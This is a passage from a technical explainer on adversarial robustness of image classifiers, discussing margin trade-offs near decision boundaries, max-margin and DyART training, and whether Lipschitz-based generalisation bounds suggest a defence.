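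Part of the conflict is geometric. If two correctly classified images from different classes are a distance D apart, their distances to the boundary cannot add up to more than D, because otherwise some point between them would need two labels. Once the boundary is halfway between them, moving it away from one image brings it closer to the other. A photograph that could show a cat or a dog should probably be near the boundary, and forcing the boundary away from it can cause mistakes on similar images.

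Enlarging distances that already exceed the attack size also has little benefit. Moving the boundary from 20/255 to 30/255 away from an image does not improve robust accuracy at 8/255. For this reason, max-margin training and DyART both stop enlarging distances beyond a limit. In 2022, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli improved robust training by reducing unnecessary increases in distance along adversarial directions.

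### Do the 2017 bounds suggest a defence?

Bartlett and colleagues asked whether their generalisation bounds could suggest a defence against adversarial examples. Lipschitz-constrained training comes closest to a positive answer. The bounds are lower for networks whose output margins are large relative to a scale that includes the product of the layers' spectral norms. Constrained training keeps this product at or below 1 and raises the margins.

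In such a network, the share of images whose output margin exceeds √2 · ε is a lower bound on robust accuracy against attacks of l2 size ε. Researchers could then extend the generalisation bound to cover attacks, but the result would be useful only if the bound's complexity term were small enough.

The bounds are less useful for ordinary networks, whose Lipschitz constants are too large for a meaningful guarantee. In the examples of Vardi and colleagues, the network with the larger normalised margin was easier to attack. Adversarial training, which underlies the strongest defences against known attacks, does not use the bounds.
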